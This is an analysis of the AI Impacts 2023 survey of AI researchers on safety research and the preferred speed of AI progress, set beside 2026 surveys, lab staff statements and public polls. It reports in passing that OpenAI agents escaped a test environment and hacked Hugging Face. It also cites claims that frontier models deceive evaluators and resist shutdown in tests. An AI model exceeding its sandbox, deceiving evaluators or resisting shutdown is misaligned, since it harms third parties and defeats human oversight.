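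The question also left open who would provide the money or time. "Society" could mean governments, AI companies or researchers who switch topics, and respondents didn't have to name anything they would give up, which made it easy to favour more safety research. The respondents are also AI researchers, and interpretability and verification are the kind of work their field does, so some of them may simply have wanted more money for AI research.

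When asked to compare Russell's problem with other problems in AI, only 31% of respondents thought work on it was more valuable. The 70% support for more safety research therefore can't be read as a vote for moving researchers from other AI problems to alignment. The gap between 70% and 31% doesn't cleanly measure how soft that support is, though, because Russell's problem is only one part of safety research. A respondent could want much more work on bias or misuse without thinking Russell's problem was especially valuable.

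## Whether respondents wanted AI progress faster or slower

Respondents could want more safety research without wanting AI to slow down, and AI Impacts asked about the two separately. It asked which worldwide speed of AI progress until late 2028 "would make you feel most optimistic for humanity's future". It also instructed respondents: "Assume any change in speed affects all projects equally."

Of the 675 people who answered, 29 chose "other". Grace and colleagues left those out, so the percentages are shares of the remaining 646. The head counts below are calculated from these percentages.

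| Preferred rate of progress | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% | 31 |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | 193 |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 174 |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% | 147 |
| Much faster | 15.6% | 101 |

### Four headlines from one table

A journalist could truthfully report any of these:

- 61.6% of AI researchers want progress to stay at its current speed or slow down.
- 65.3% want it to stay at its current speed or accelerate.
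- 73.1% want the speed to change.
- 79.6% want the current speed or something close to it.

The first two add up to 126.9% because both include the 174 people who chose the current speed. Without them, 38.4% wanted faster progress and 34.7% wanted slower, a gap of 3.7 points. Both shares come from the same people, so the standard error of the gap is

√((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n) = √((0.384 + 0.347 − 0.037²)/646),

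or about 3.4 points. If the two camps were really the same size, chance would still produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. Participation bias could easily be bigger than that too. So the survey doesn't show which camp is larger.

Respondents who wanted faster progress tended to want a bigger change than those who wanted slower progress. Of those who wanted faster progress, 41% chose "much faster", while only 14% of those who wanted slower progress chose "much slower". Overall, more than three times as many people chose "much faster" as "much slower", a difference that chance can't plausibly explain. Grace and colleagues correctly say that large departures from the current speed were less popular, but their summary doesn't show this imbalance.

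The answer options were vague, though. Someone who had supported the March 2023 call to pause the training of the largest models could have chosen either of the "slower" options, and the survey offered no option for stopping progress.

The preprint's abstract mentions that researchers disagreed about whether AI progress should be faster or slower, and that they broadly agreed safety research deserves more priority. Grace and colleagues kept the agreement in the journal version's abstract but cut the disagreement, though the paper still has the full results. The cut may just have saved space, but anyone who reads only the newer abstract won't learn that at least as many researchers wanted faster progress as slower.

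### What the question left out

Respondents were told to assume that all projects would change speed equally, which removes the most common objection to slowing down, that rivals would race ahead. A researcher who thinks it would be a disaster for one country to slow down alone could still choose "much slower". The 34.7% therefore can't be counted as support for a slowdown by one company or country.

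AI Impacts also asked how respondents would feel about different speeds, not which policies they supported. Respondents didn't have to say who would change the speed, how, or with what downsides. Someone might feel more hopeful if AI progressed slowly and still oppose any law needed to slow it. The preprint's caption to the results describes the question as being about which speed "would be best for humanity's future", which is close to what respondents saw but a bit more like a policy judgement.

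"Current speed" meant the speed of October 2023, about seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4. The phrase was ambiguous even then, because most respondents thought the field was accelerating. When AI Impacts asked them to compare the two halves of their time in their own area, 60% said progress had been faster in the second half and 17% said the first. For someone who expected the acceleration to continue, five more years at the current speed would be slower than what would otherwise happen. Some of the 174 respondents who chose this middle option may have been content with the pace, and others may have wanted to stop the acceleration, but their answers don't distinguish the two groups.

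### Wanting faster progress and more safety research

70% of respondents wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, but only 34.7% wanted slower progress. Both questions went to random groups of the same respondents, so, ignoring sampling error, at least 35% (70 − 34.7) wanted more safety research but not a slowdown. That is at least half of everyone who wanted more safety research.

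Since 70% of respondents wanted more safety research and 38.4% wanted faster progress, between 8% and 38% must have wanted both. If the two opinions were unrelated, the figure would be about 27%. Grace and colleagues don't report the actual overlap, but it could be calculated from the anonymized answers of respondents who got both questions.

A researcher could consistently hold both views. They might expect AI to do a great deal of good and want those benefits sooner, with more people working to prevent accidents. Or they might think that safety research needs capable models to study. The questionnaire allowed for something like this by excluding from its definition of safety research any risk reduction that "is already accomplished" by making systems more capable.

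Wanting more safety research conflicts with wanting faster AI progress if safety research can't keep up. Suppose capabilities double in the time it takes safety researchers to solve one problem, and each doubling creates two new problems. More safety researchers would help, but so would more time. The survey had no question about whether respondents thought safety research was falling behind in this way.

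### Whether researchers have changed their minds

The University College London survey of mid-2024 included a similar question with stronger wording. Tech Brew reports that four in ten of the researchers said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% were in favour. This is compatible with the near tie AI Impacts found, because someone who wanted somewhat faster progress could easily reject "as quickly as possible". That wording is closer to "much faster", which only 15.6% chose in 2023. The two surveys don't show a trend in either direction.

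In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. If that result were directly comparable with the 2023 figure of 34.7%, support for a slowdown would have risen by at least 15 points.

The question about frontier development isn't directly comparable with AI Impacts' question, which covered global AI progress of every kind. Frontier development means work on the most capable models, which only a few companies do, so a researcher could want it to slow down and still want medical imaging to speed up. The option of stopping probably matters less, because anyone who wanted to stop in 2023 would presumably have chosen "much slower". The mix of respondents could matter a lot, though. A survey with a larger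 share of people who work on safety than AI Impacts' had could find a majority for slowing down even if nobody had changed their mind.

Some real change in opinion still seems likely, given what happened in between. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and by then the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research. But the two percentages don't show how much of the difference is due to changed opinion. Measuring that would require asking the 2023 question again, with the same wording and the same kind of sample. AI Impacts may have done so in its unpublished 2024 round, but that was before most of these events.

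### A request for brakes

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By 28 July, 1,134 people had signed it, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the number has grown since. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines.

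The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they didn't ask for a pause. They argued that once AI does AI research, capabilities may grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, so society may need "the option to buy time". No company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody can yet coordinate a slowdown among all of them.

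In 2023, AI Impacts told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. The 2026 signatories asked for a way to make that assumption true. Someone who chose "current speed" in 2023, or even "somewhat faster", could have signed without contradiction, because having a way to slow progress doesn't commit anyone to using it. For the same reason, the statement is weak evidence that more people had come to want slower progress. It also can't show what share of lab employees agree, since people who disagreed didn't sign.

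Others have gone further, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who published an essay in September calling on the industry to slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly agreed. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit that month rather than contribute to what he saw as a race between the two companies. In November Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, called for a pause until alignment and security are much better, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026).

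### The public is less divided

In a poll that the Associated Press and NORC published in October 2026, 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reports that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

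In both the AP-NORC poll of the public and the 2023 survey of researchers, 27% chose the middle answer. Among the rest, the public favored caution by eight to one, while the researchers split almost evenly. Wording probably doesn't explain a difference that large, but timing might, because three eventful years separate the two surveys. Saying AI is developing "too fast" is also not quite the same as wanting a worldwide slowdown. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes the AP-NORC result as about AI development in the US. Some respondents may also have meant only that the law should catch up.

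More than one pollster has found this. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five differently worded national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

### The arguments on each side

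AI Impacts didn't ask respondents for their reasons, but AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a survey of US voters, summarizes the public arguments for and against early regulation. Opponents say that AI lets small businesses work on a scale once limited to large firms, and that regulating too soon would sacrifice such gains and lose ground to China. Supporters answer that frontier models already deceive evaluators and resist shutdown in controlled tests. They add that the same abilities that speed up drug discovery also make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier, and that failures people tolerate today won't be acceptable once AI runs critical infrastructure.

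Whether AI progress should be faster or slower depends largely on whether extra time would make AI safer. Suppose that with a one-year delay, the world loses one year of AI's benefits but the chance of a permanent catastrophe falls by one percentage point. The delay is worthwhile if the future at stake is worth more than a hundred such years. If the delay doesn't lower the risk, the world loses a year of benefits and gains nothing. Two researchers who both put the risk at 5% could therefore disagree completely about speed, which may partly explain why respondents were so split.

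The main argument against slowing down is competition with China. President Trump rejected the September calls for a slowdown, arguing that the US is ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". This is a serious objection to an American slowdown but a much weaker one to a joint slowdown, which is the only kind the 2023 respondents had to consider. A joint slowdown would be hard to arrange, however. At the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought an agreement could be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. China called the American companies' appeal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are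 US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

Even people whose job is national security don't all think the race is worth the risk. In a survey described in IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most of the national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership. (The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, supported that survey.)

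Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, says that companies doing something very dangerous should "just slow down" (*AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, September 2026). He thinks AI companies exaggerate how much they need everyone else to slow down first. Their behaviour gives him some support, since OpenAI and Anthropic both launched new models in the same month that their chief executives called for a slower pace, although OpenAI said it had held back a more powerful one.
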